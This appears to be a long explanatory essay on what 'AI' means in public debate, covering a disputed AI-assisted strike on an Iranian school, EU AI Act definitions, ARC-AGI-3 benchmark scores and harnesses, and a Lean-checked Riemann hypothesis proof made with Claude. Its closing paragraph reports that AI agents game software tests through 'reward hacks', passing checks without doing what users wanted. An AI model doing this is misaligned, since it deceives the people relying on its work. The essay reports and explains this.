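The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The public therefore does not know whether any language model handled a document about the school, whether Maven ranked the site, or how long the last reviewer spent on it. The September report is the best reason to think AI contributed, but until the findings come out, outsiders cannot tell which technology the investigators meant by "AI-assisted targeting".

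### Five meanings of "AI chose the target"

The sentence can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | Technology | Evidence by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image software mistook the school for a military building | Computer vision | None of these accounts describes this, and the compound was already a known site |
| Maven put an outdated record on a list of targets | Data fusion | Klare's account of a preliminary military assessment supports it; Albergotti's sources describe a list made by people |
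| A language model proposed the school or ranked it | Claude or another model | Disputed in general, and unknown for this target |
| Officers approved the target because they trusted the list | Any of these, plus human review | Fits the reported findings, which remain unpublished |
| A machine attacked without human approval | Autonomous weapon | None of these accounts describes this, and Amodei says people decide |

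Each claim implies a different fix. If the record was wrong, a better image detector would not have helped unless someone had used it on the site and compared new pictures with old ones. If officers trusted the list too much, correcting this one record would not prevent the next mistake.

The loose version of the claim has spread to the OECD's database of AI incidents, where the entry *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) states that "the AI's recommendations" led to civilian casualties, "including a school bombing". An AI system wrote the entry, according to its label, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view.

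In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) notes that the strike came days after a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and that this timing set off speculation about Claude. Crootof, a law professor, thinks bad data was the most likely cause and blames the process for selecting targets. The Pentagon had closed the offices it set up after 2022 to reduce civilian harm.

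The software still matters. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every minute and a half. Many officers presumably worked in parallel, and people had vetted some of the sites earlier, so the average is not the time anyone spent on a target. Even so, faster planning leaves less time to notice that a record is ten years old. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error", which would mean that software working as designed can make a disaster more likely.

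### What people take "AI" to mean

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, the Pew Research Center gave about 11,000 American adults six multiple-choice questions about which everyday products use AI. Only 30% answered all six correctly. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023) reports that about half recognised the use of AI in spam filters, which have been sorting mail for decades, while roughly two thirds recognised it in a customer service chatbot.

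Public opinion of AI depends heavily on what it is used for. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 British adults on specific applications. Nearly nine in ten considered software that assesses cancer risk beneficial, while about seven in ten were concerned about autonomous weapons. A single question about whether "AI" is good or bad would have hidden this difference. The survey took place in late 2022, when the public had hardly any experience with chatbots.

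A system's name affects how people judge it, even when the system stays the same. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 people, in which they varied the name for systems that make or support decisions, using terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term changed how complex people thought a system was and, in some settings, how much they trusted it. The experiments measured first impressions of descriptions, and someone who works with a system every day may care less about its name. But most people form their opinion of military or medical software from descriptions. Two surveys on the same software could also get different results because one used the term "AI" and the other "computer program".

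In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch. Articles also linked AI more closely to danger, described a different kind of threat and attributed different human qualities to the technology. The study cannot show what readers concluded, but it suggests how someone who had read mostly about chatbots might picture one when a 2026 headline blamed "AI" for a bombing.

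### Predictive and generative AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor open their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by imagining a world whose only word for transport is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment, some thinking of bicycles and others of lorries. A breakthrough in spacecraft leads buyers to expect faster cars. Narayanan and Kapoor believe public debate about AI is confused in much the same way.

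Their main distinction is between predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI, as they use the term, forecasts what will happen to people so that an institution can decide how to treat them. A court may use it to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, or an employer to guess which applicant will do well. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes chatbots. They regard generative AI as immature and often unreliable but useful. They are much harsher about predictive AI, which they think often fails to do what its sellers promise and in many cases never will.

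Their reason concerns the task more than the software. A tumour is usually visible in a mammogram, so a better network can find more tumours. Whether a defendant will be arrested next year depends partly on events that have not happened, such as losing a job or meeting a particular police patrol, and more computing cannot find those in a court file. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams detailed data on several thousand American families and asked them to predict six outcomes, such as a child's school grades at 15. The best entries, many of which used machine learning, were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

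One can object that some forecasts work well enough to be useful. Banks have relied on credit scores for decades, and a hospital that predicts tomorrow's admissions slightly better than chance can plan its shifts a little better. The argument against forecasting is strongest where a wrong forecast about one person does serious harm, and weaker where small gains add up over many cases.

The generative and predictive categories also don't cover every system. Transpara estimates whether a cancer is already present, so it is neither generative nor predictive in this sense, although engineers often call any program that outputs a probability "predictive". Like face recognition and Maven's image detectors, it classifies what a picture shows. Maven as a whole contains a detector, a ranking system and a generative model, so no single label covers it.

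Another division, between narrow and general AI, has become confusing for chatbots. IBM's page on the types of AI classifies ChatGPT as narrow because it is limited to the single task of text-based chat. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued the opposite in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), largely because such models can handle so many topics and tasks. IBM's reasoning treats the format as the task. Someone who works entirely by email might draft contracts in the morning and debug software in the afternoon, and nobody would say that person can do only one task. A chatbot is therefore not narrow in the sense that Transpara is. Whether it should be called AGI is a separate question, which is harder to answer because the term's meaning keeps shifting.

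### When evidence about one technology goes to another

When a single word covers all these systems, a finding about one can look like evidence about the rest. A hospital manager who reads that "AI" detected more cancers in the mammography trial might conclude that a chatbot can be trusted with a patient's symptoms. But Transpara does one task, on one kind of image, with a radiologist checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, separates "perceptual tasks", where software flags something in an image, from open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor has to weigh loose information and form a plan. Its strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. Chatbots may also help with diagnosis, but it would take trials of chatbots to show that.

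The same mistake can be made about the Minab strike in several ways. Air Force Times cited Maven's 60% accuracy in recognising objects when discussing the school. That figure is relevant to finding hidden vehicles from the air, but has little relevance to a fixed compound that was already in a database.

In November 2026 the testing company Vals published results from simulated targeting with Claude Opus 5.5. The model labelled a primary school in Iran a military target in about 70% of runs, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). This is a reason to worry about using that model for targeting, but it is weak evidence about what happened in February, because Opus 5.5 is a later model and nobody has shown that the military gave any language model the task that Vals simulated.

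Defenders of AI can make the same error. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have missed the school, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have found it. Image comparison software and a language model with a search tool might each have done so. But officers were using Maven, which did not prevent the strike, and Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for an image comparison. Maven's use in the strike can't be defended on the grounds that some AI system could have found the school if someone had used it differently.

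### The case for a broad word

People can still reasonably say "AI", because products increasingly combine technologies and a buyer or regulator has to judge the whole product. Examining Maven's parts separately helps explain a failure, but the officer using it sees a single list and has to decide whether to trust it.

Some failures also occur across very different machines. People tend to defer to a computer's output even when they are supposed to be checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Crootof gives the example of the warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In Crootof's account, the ship's combat system displayed the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and the crew believed it despite contrary data. O'Connor cites the same disaster as one that happened without "any AI to speak of". Both descriptions are reasonable,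 and the lesson about automation bias applies to older systems like this one as well as to neural networks and chatbots.

Methods also change faster than institutions. Maven started with image detectors and had a language model seven years later, so a rule for "computer vision targeting software" would have been out of date within a single contract. A broad term like "AI" suits rules about responsibility, testing and human review, which should still apply when the method changes, but it is much less suited to claims about what works, because those depend on the program and the task.

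### How the EU's AI Act draws the lines

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, uses both a broad term and a narrower one. The broad term, "AI system", covers a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after release but does not have to.

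The definition depends mainly on the word "infers", which separates AI from software that only follows rules written by people. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission excludes, for example, a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula. Deep Blue, one of the most famous AI systems in history, would probably be excluded too. AlphaZero would be included because it learned how to judge positions.

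The Act's narrower term is "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A model becomes part of an AI system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. Claude is a general-purpose model in this sense, and a bank's help desk built on Claude is an AI system. The Act therefore puts some duties on the company that develops the model and others on those who build and use products with it.

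"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rough test based on computing power. A model is presumably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Engineers estimate the operations for a typical language model as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

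because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections. A model with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens comes to about 9.6 × 10²², just below the line. The Act has a second line at 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times higher. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has to assess and reduce serious dangers.

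The amount of computing used in training is an awkward proxy for breadth, because a company can use a great deal of it to train a single skill. The Commission allows for this by not counting a model that only transcribes speech as general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. The measure also becomes less reliable as better training methods produce the same abilities with less computing. But a developer can calculate it before the model is finished, whereas testing breadth requires a finished model and agreement on which tasks to include.

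Under these definitions, Transpara is an AI system but not a general-purpose model. It counts as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Maven is also an AI system, and it contains a general-purpose model. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover Maven's use in war, even by a European army.

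## ARC-AGI-3, a test meant to show what models lack

Any test of breadth needs a list of tasks, and a developer who knows the list can train for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess after millions of games against itself. By Chollet's measure, someone who plays decently after fifty games is far more intelligent than AlphaZero, despite being a far worse player.

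Chollet defined AGI in the same terms. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system that efficiently learns new skills and solves problems nobody designed or trained it to solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run his tests, adds that an AGI must be able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that learned slowly but could eventually do most office jobs would not meet this definition, although many buyers care about what a system can do and might not mind how slowly it learned.

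### The first two versions

Chollet published his first test, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, alongside the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers do not help. The rules rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, simple shapes and counting.

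Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20%, using software that tried huge numbers of small programs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, attributes language models' breakthrough to the written reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and o3. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People took about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version, and the best entry in that year's competition solved 24%. In November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, so both are now saturated.

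Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. Models receive the grids as digits, while people see each digit as a fixed colour. During a test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its written reasoning. These match the foundation's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that new ones differed little from those the models had already seen. It designed the third version's hidden games to differ from the public ones.

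### What a player has to do

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only after an action, so quick reflexes are no advantage. The model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but do not explain what winning means.

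In the public game cd82, one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the player wins by recreating the picture shown in the top left corner. The player has to discover all of this. Pressing keys to see what changes is exploration, the first of four abilities the foundation wants to test. Modelling means turning those observations into rules that predict what the next press will do. Goal-setting means working out that the goal is to recreate the picture. Planning and execution means finding the right series of turns and dips, and changing it when something goes wrong.

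The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine its rules with new ones. The designers avoided letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that random key-pressing would almost never complete a level beyond the first. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means the foundation uses them to test companies' models through the companies' own servers. It keeps the last 55 for its annual competition.

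### The human baseline

The foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people attempted each game, once each and without instructions. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people can solve each game, and many individual players failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Most of the testers had presumably played a video game before, so they weren't complete beginners and would know to try the keys and see what moved.

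### Scoring one level

A model gets a score for each level it completes, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines as

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who finished that level from fewest actions to most and takes the one in the middle, or the slower of the two in the middle. It originally used the second-best player, but changed this in April because one lucky run could set the standard for everybody.

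Suppose four people finish the third level of a game, in 14, 17, 20 and 31 actions. The baseline is 20. A model that takes 30 actions scores (20/30)², or 0.44. A model that takes 40 scores 0.25, so it loses three quarters of the credit by taking twice as many actions as the baseline. For 16 actions the formula gives 1.56, which the cap reduces to 1.15. The foundation stops a model that reaches five times the baseline, here 100 actions, where the score would be only 0.04. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a slightly different formula that would cap the score at 1.32, but the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) describes it, caps it at 1.15.

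Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15, so a score of 0.44 on the third level adds 3/15 × 0.44, or about 9 points out of 100, to the game's score. A model that never finishes the fifth level cannot get more than 10/15, or 67%, for the game, however fast it plays the others. The total is the average over all games. A model can reach 100% overall while playing a few levels less efficiently than the baseline, because extra credit on other levels can offset the loss.

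Only actions in the game count towards the ARC-AGI-3 score. Writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before pressing a key does not lower a model's score. The test therefore measures how much experience of a game a system needs, not how much computing it uses to learn from that experience.

### The low scores of spring and summer

No leading model reached 1% when the test came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and examined 160 recordings of their play to find out why they scored so low. In cd82, Opus had identified the key that turned the bucket by step 4 and had seen the other key dip paint by step 6, but it never combined the two into a plan. The models also mistook games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Passing a level sometimes reinforced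 a mistake. In a game called ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then kept the same idea on the second level and made no progress.

The foundation concluded that the models noticed individual effects but did not combine them into an understanding of the game. By July, OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.78% on the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the foundation's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

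OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, called compaction, replaces an overly long conversation with a summary. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. In the spring recordings, the failure to connect step 4 with step 6 may therefore have been partly a failure of memory, though mistaking a game for Tetris probably wasn't.

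Even with better memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimated the average human tester would score. The 38.3% can't be compared with the 7.78%, which comes from the semi-private games. The foundation describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in its paper, but as harder in its published testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with the foundation's harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, are consistent with the paper's description.

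### Two harnesses and two sets of scores

In September 2026 the foundation began reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model's visible replies carry over from turn to turn, so it can keep notes in them, but its private reasoning does not. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each company designed for its own model. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, these were preserved reasoning and compaction.

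These are the main scores on the semi-private games:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% (probably) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
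| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation's results table gives one score per model without naming the harness. Opus 5's score almost certainly comes from the Standard harness, because the foundation did not publish adapter scores until September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Standard scores for the October and November models.

The choice of harness can also change which model scores highest. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

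ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down the results by reasoning setting. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the Standard harness at the maximum setting. At "none", Astra does little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit there presumably came from keeping a better record of the game.

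### Should the score belong to the model or the system?

The foundation originally refused to count results from special harnesses in its official scores. People tested at the testing centre get no preparation, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI should not need any either. A good harness can contain a lot of its designers' intelligence. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves.

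The foundation also had evidence that harness gains may not carry over to new games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after working with three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that Opus could read the grids and that a strategy fitted to a few games does not measure general ability. The first conclusion is in dispute, since *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes scores on the test more to perception than to planning.

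Other harnesses have done well across all the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. With Schema, a model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. The public games have 183 levels in total, according to the accompanying paper, *Schema* (2026). Two Claude models scored about 99% with the harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%, compared with 13.3% with the foundation's harness. When a game went badly, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This raised the scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of about 80 points.

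An open-source model can also score well with help. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran one on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested ideas in short bursts of moves and saved both confirmed and rejected rules in files it could read later. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, higher than Astra with the Standard harness, although the games and conditions were different. Frieder credits the result to many small improvements, including extra training, rather than to any single one.

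OpenAI's case for the adapter is much stronger than the case for a harness built around these games. OpenAI trains the model to work with its earlier reasoning, and customers use it that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, so removing a model's earlier reasoning makes the comparison less fair. Chollet seems to accept part of this argument. Noqta, a company blog, quotes him as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" while allowing general settings that every customer can use.

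The Standard score is still better for comparing models over time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the coverage of Astra's launch, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is a huge improvement. But the 99.9% is more informative for someone deciding what to let Astra do, because anyone can switch on the same settings.

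### How Astra played, and what it cost

Astra's notes were unusually compact. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it planned several moves ahead with the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours. Elsewhere it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything and which way they faced. Nobody had given it this notation, and ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

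In the run with the adapter and maximum reasoning, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could complete the games, because it thought the systems would need far more exploration. Brute-force programs do, but the best language models tend either to miss the rules or, once they work them out, to play about as efficiently as people.

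In a separate trial with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for the patrols, and checked their predictions against the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize does not treat these results as a comparison with people.

Astra was much less efficient with money than with moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished. The 62.7% run with the Standard harness cost more, at $26,098. Across all settings, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved with both harnesses. This fits OpenAI's account that without the adapter, the model has to keep working things out again.

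### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

OpenAI presented Astra as the start of an AGI era, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is true of few jobs.

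In its study of human players, the foundation wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Within months the gap in that dataset had closed, and the foundation was planning another test. The two positions are consistent, though they may look like moving the goalposts. If AGI means being able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, then a system that fails at games people typically finish in about eight minutes is not AGI, but success shows only that it can learn this kind of game.

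A test of this sort can refute a claim to AGI but can't confirm one. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges this limitation, describing the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". In practice the foundation would have to keep looking until it could no longer find anything that ordinary people learn more easily than the best models do.

According to Faisal, the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. The earlier versions were informative because ordinary people could do tasks that leading models could not. Such tasks may be getting harder to find, since most people rarely invent anything and may also find a test of invention difficult.

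## The Riemann hypothesis proof and tasks with checkable answers

Research mathematics can show whether a language model can help discover something that nobody knew. It cannot show whether a machine has ordinary human abilities, because few people ever prove a new theorem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The proof is correct. People disagree about how much the proof depended on him, and about whether the same methods will work outside mathematics, where a computer often cannot check the answer.

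### What Alpöge and Claude proved

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate, written li(x), of how many primes there are up to x. Up to one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can become.

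Bernhard Riemann put it forward in 1859 as a conjecture about the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum only settles on a value when the real part is above 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to other values of s. The sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, which is why the function gives information about primes. The extended function is zero at −2, −4 and the other negative even numbers, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all these other points have real part 1/2.

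According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For every x from 2,657 upwards, it implies that

|number of primes up to x − li(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π

At one million, the limit is about 550 and the actual error is 130. A single zero off the line would make the error exceed this limit for some larger x.

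The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function but are used to study particular families of primes, such as those ending in 7. The generalised hypothesis limits how unevenly primes can divide among the possible last digits.

### What the person did and what the model did

Alpöge described the work in a four-page letter, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so he has a reason to praise it, but he also knows best who thought of what.

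He and Claude had worked together for months. Howlett reported in August 2026, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. The letter's timeline of the proof starts on 6 October, with an announcement by OpenAI about a "Stepanov determinant", and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis.

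Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers, and the name Stepanov refers to one way of proving it. Stepanov's argument limits the number of solutions, N, of an equation. It builds a function that is zero at every solution, with each zero counted m times, where m is called the multiplicity. A function of degree D has at most D zeros counted in this way, so N is at most D/m. Finding the multiplicity involves taking derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the argument did not carry over to ordinary primes.

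Alpöge chose the problem and the approach. He writes that he set out to combine two different ideas from a simplified "toy setting" and then guided the work to the right equivalent in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The toy setting had led them to chains of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link playing the role of multiplicity. Claude suggested that a sum over numbers up to X needs a chain of length √X. Alpöge expects that suggestion alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of such moments.

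Claude therefore supplied some of the central ideas as well as routine detail. It presumably also wrote almost all the code, because the released proof has 17 million lines and no person could type that in six weeks.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. A mathematician can therefore trust a Lean proof without following the argument, provided that the code proves the intended theorem.

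The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, not an easier one that looked similar. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not affect them.

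Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed checks by six kernels the next day.

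Nobody has yet turned the proof into something a person can read from start to finish. Rubinstein's guide to the zeta function case, which he wrote with Claude and two other AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, wrote a 940-page manuscript on the same hypothesis by hand, but he says it is far from ready.

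### Whether the need for a guide rules out AGI

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objects to claims that AI solved the problem alone. He doubts that current AI could have done so. If AGI had arrived, he argues, "you wouldn't have needed the human mathematician to guide the whole process".

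The letter supports Marcus on the facts, since Alpöge did guide the work. It is less certain that Claude needed his guidance. Claude's failure in August is some evidence that it did, but models improve quickly. Giving the same model the same problem without him would test this.

Even if Claude did need a guide, Marcus's conclusion doesn't follow. If AGI means roughly human breadth and level of ability, a system can qualify and still need help with a problem that no mathematician had solved in 167 years, even with help. Marcus may well be right that this is not AGI, but the better reason is that proving one theorem, however hard, is almost no evidence of breadth.

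Marcus's other argument is stronger. Alpöge and Claude could use Lean and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that at least hundreds of people had built up over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a special-purpose feat that "didn't generalize to all that much else". The comparison is only partly right, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use to write letters and software. But a general model can still be much better at tasks where it has a tool to check its answers.

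It is also unclear how much Lean helped find the proof. Alpöge writes that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that many of the ideas came first. Lean was certainly essential to the proof's acceptance, because hardly anyone would have trusted it otherwise. Marcus gives the proof's length as 250,000 pages, the figure in Alpöge's letter. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000.

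### Why a checker makes such a difference

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving some small result each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If a model attempts a proof 300 times and succeeds once, a reliable checker can pick out the correct proof. Without a checker, the user has 300 plausible proofs, nearly all of them wrong. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a model that lacks the necessary idea may fail all 300 times in the same way. Still, when retries take little compute, they turn a rare success into a dependable one surprisingly often.

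Checking each step also stops errors from piling up. If each of the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind the Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 23%. With Lean, Claude could find a faulty step and redo it before building on it.

In reinforcement learning, the checker supplies the reward, so its mistakes affect what the model learns. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct answer and also 5% of wrong ones. If a model makes 10,000 attempts and 100 are correct, the reviewer accepts those 100 and 495 wrong ones. About five sixths of the rewards then go to wrong answers, and training makes similar answers more likely. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, and it can check attempts continuously without a person.

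Software tests are a weaker kind of checker, because a program can pass them without doing what its user wanted. METR, which evaluates AI models, looks for such "reward hacks" when it scores agents. In January 2026, it changed or removed some of its tasks because they were confusing, had scoring errors or were too easy to cheat (METR, 2026).

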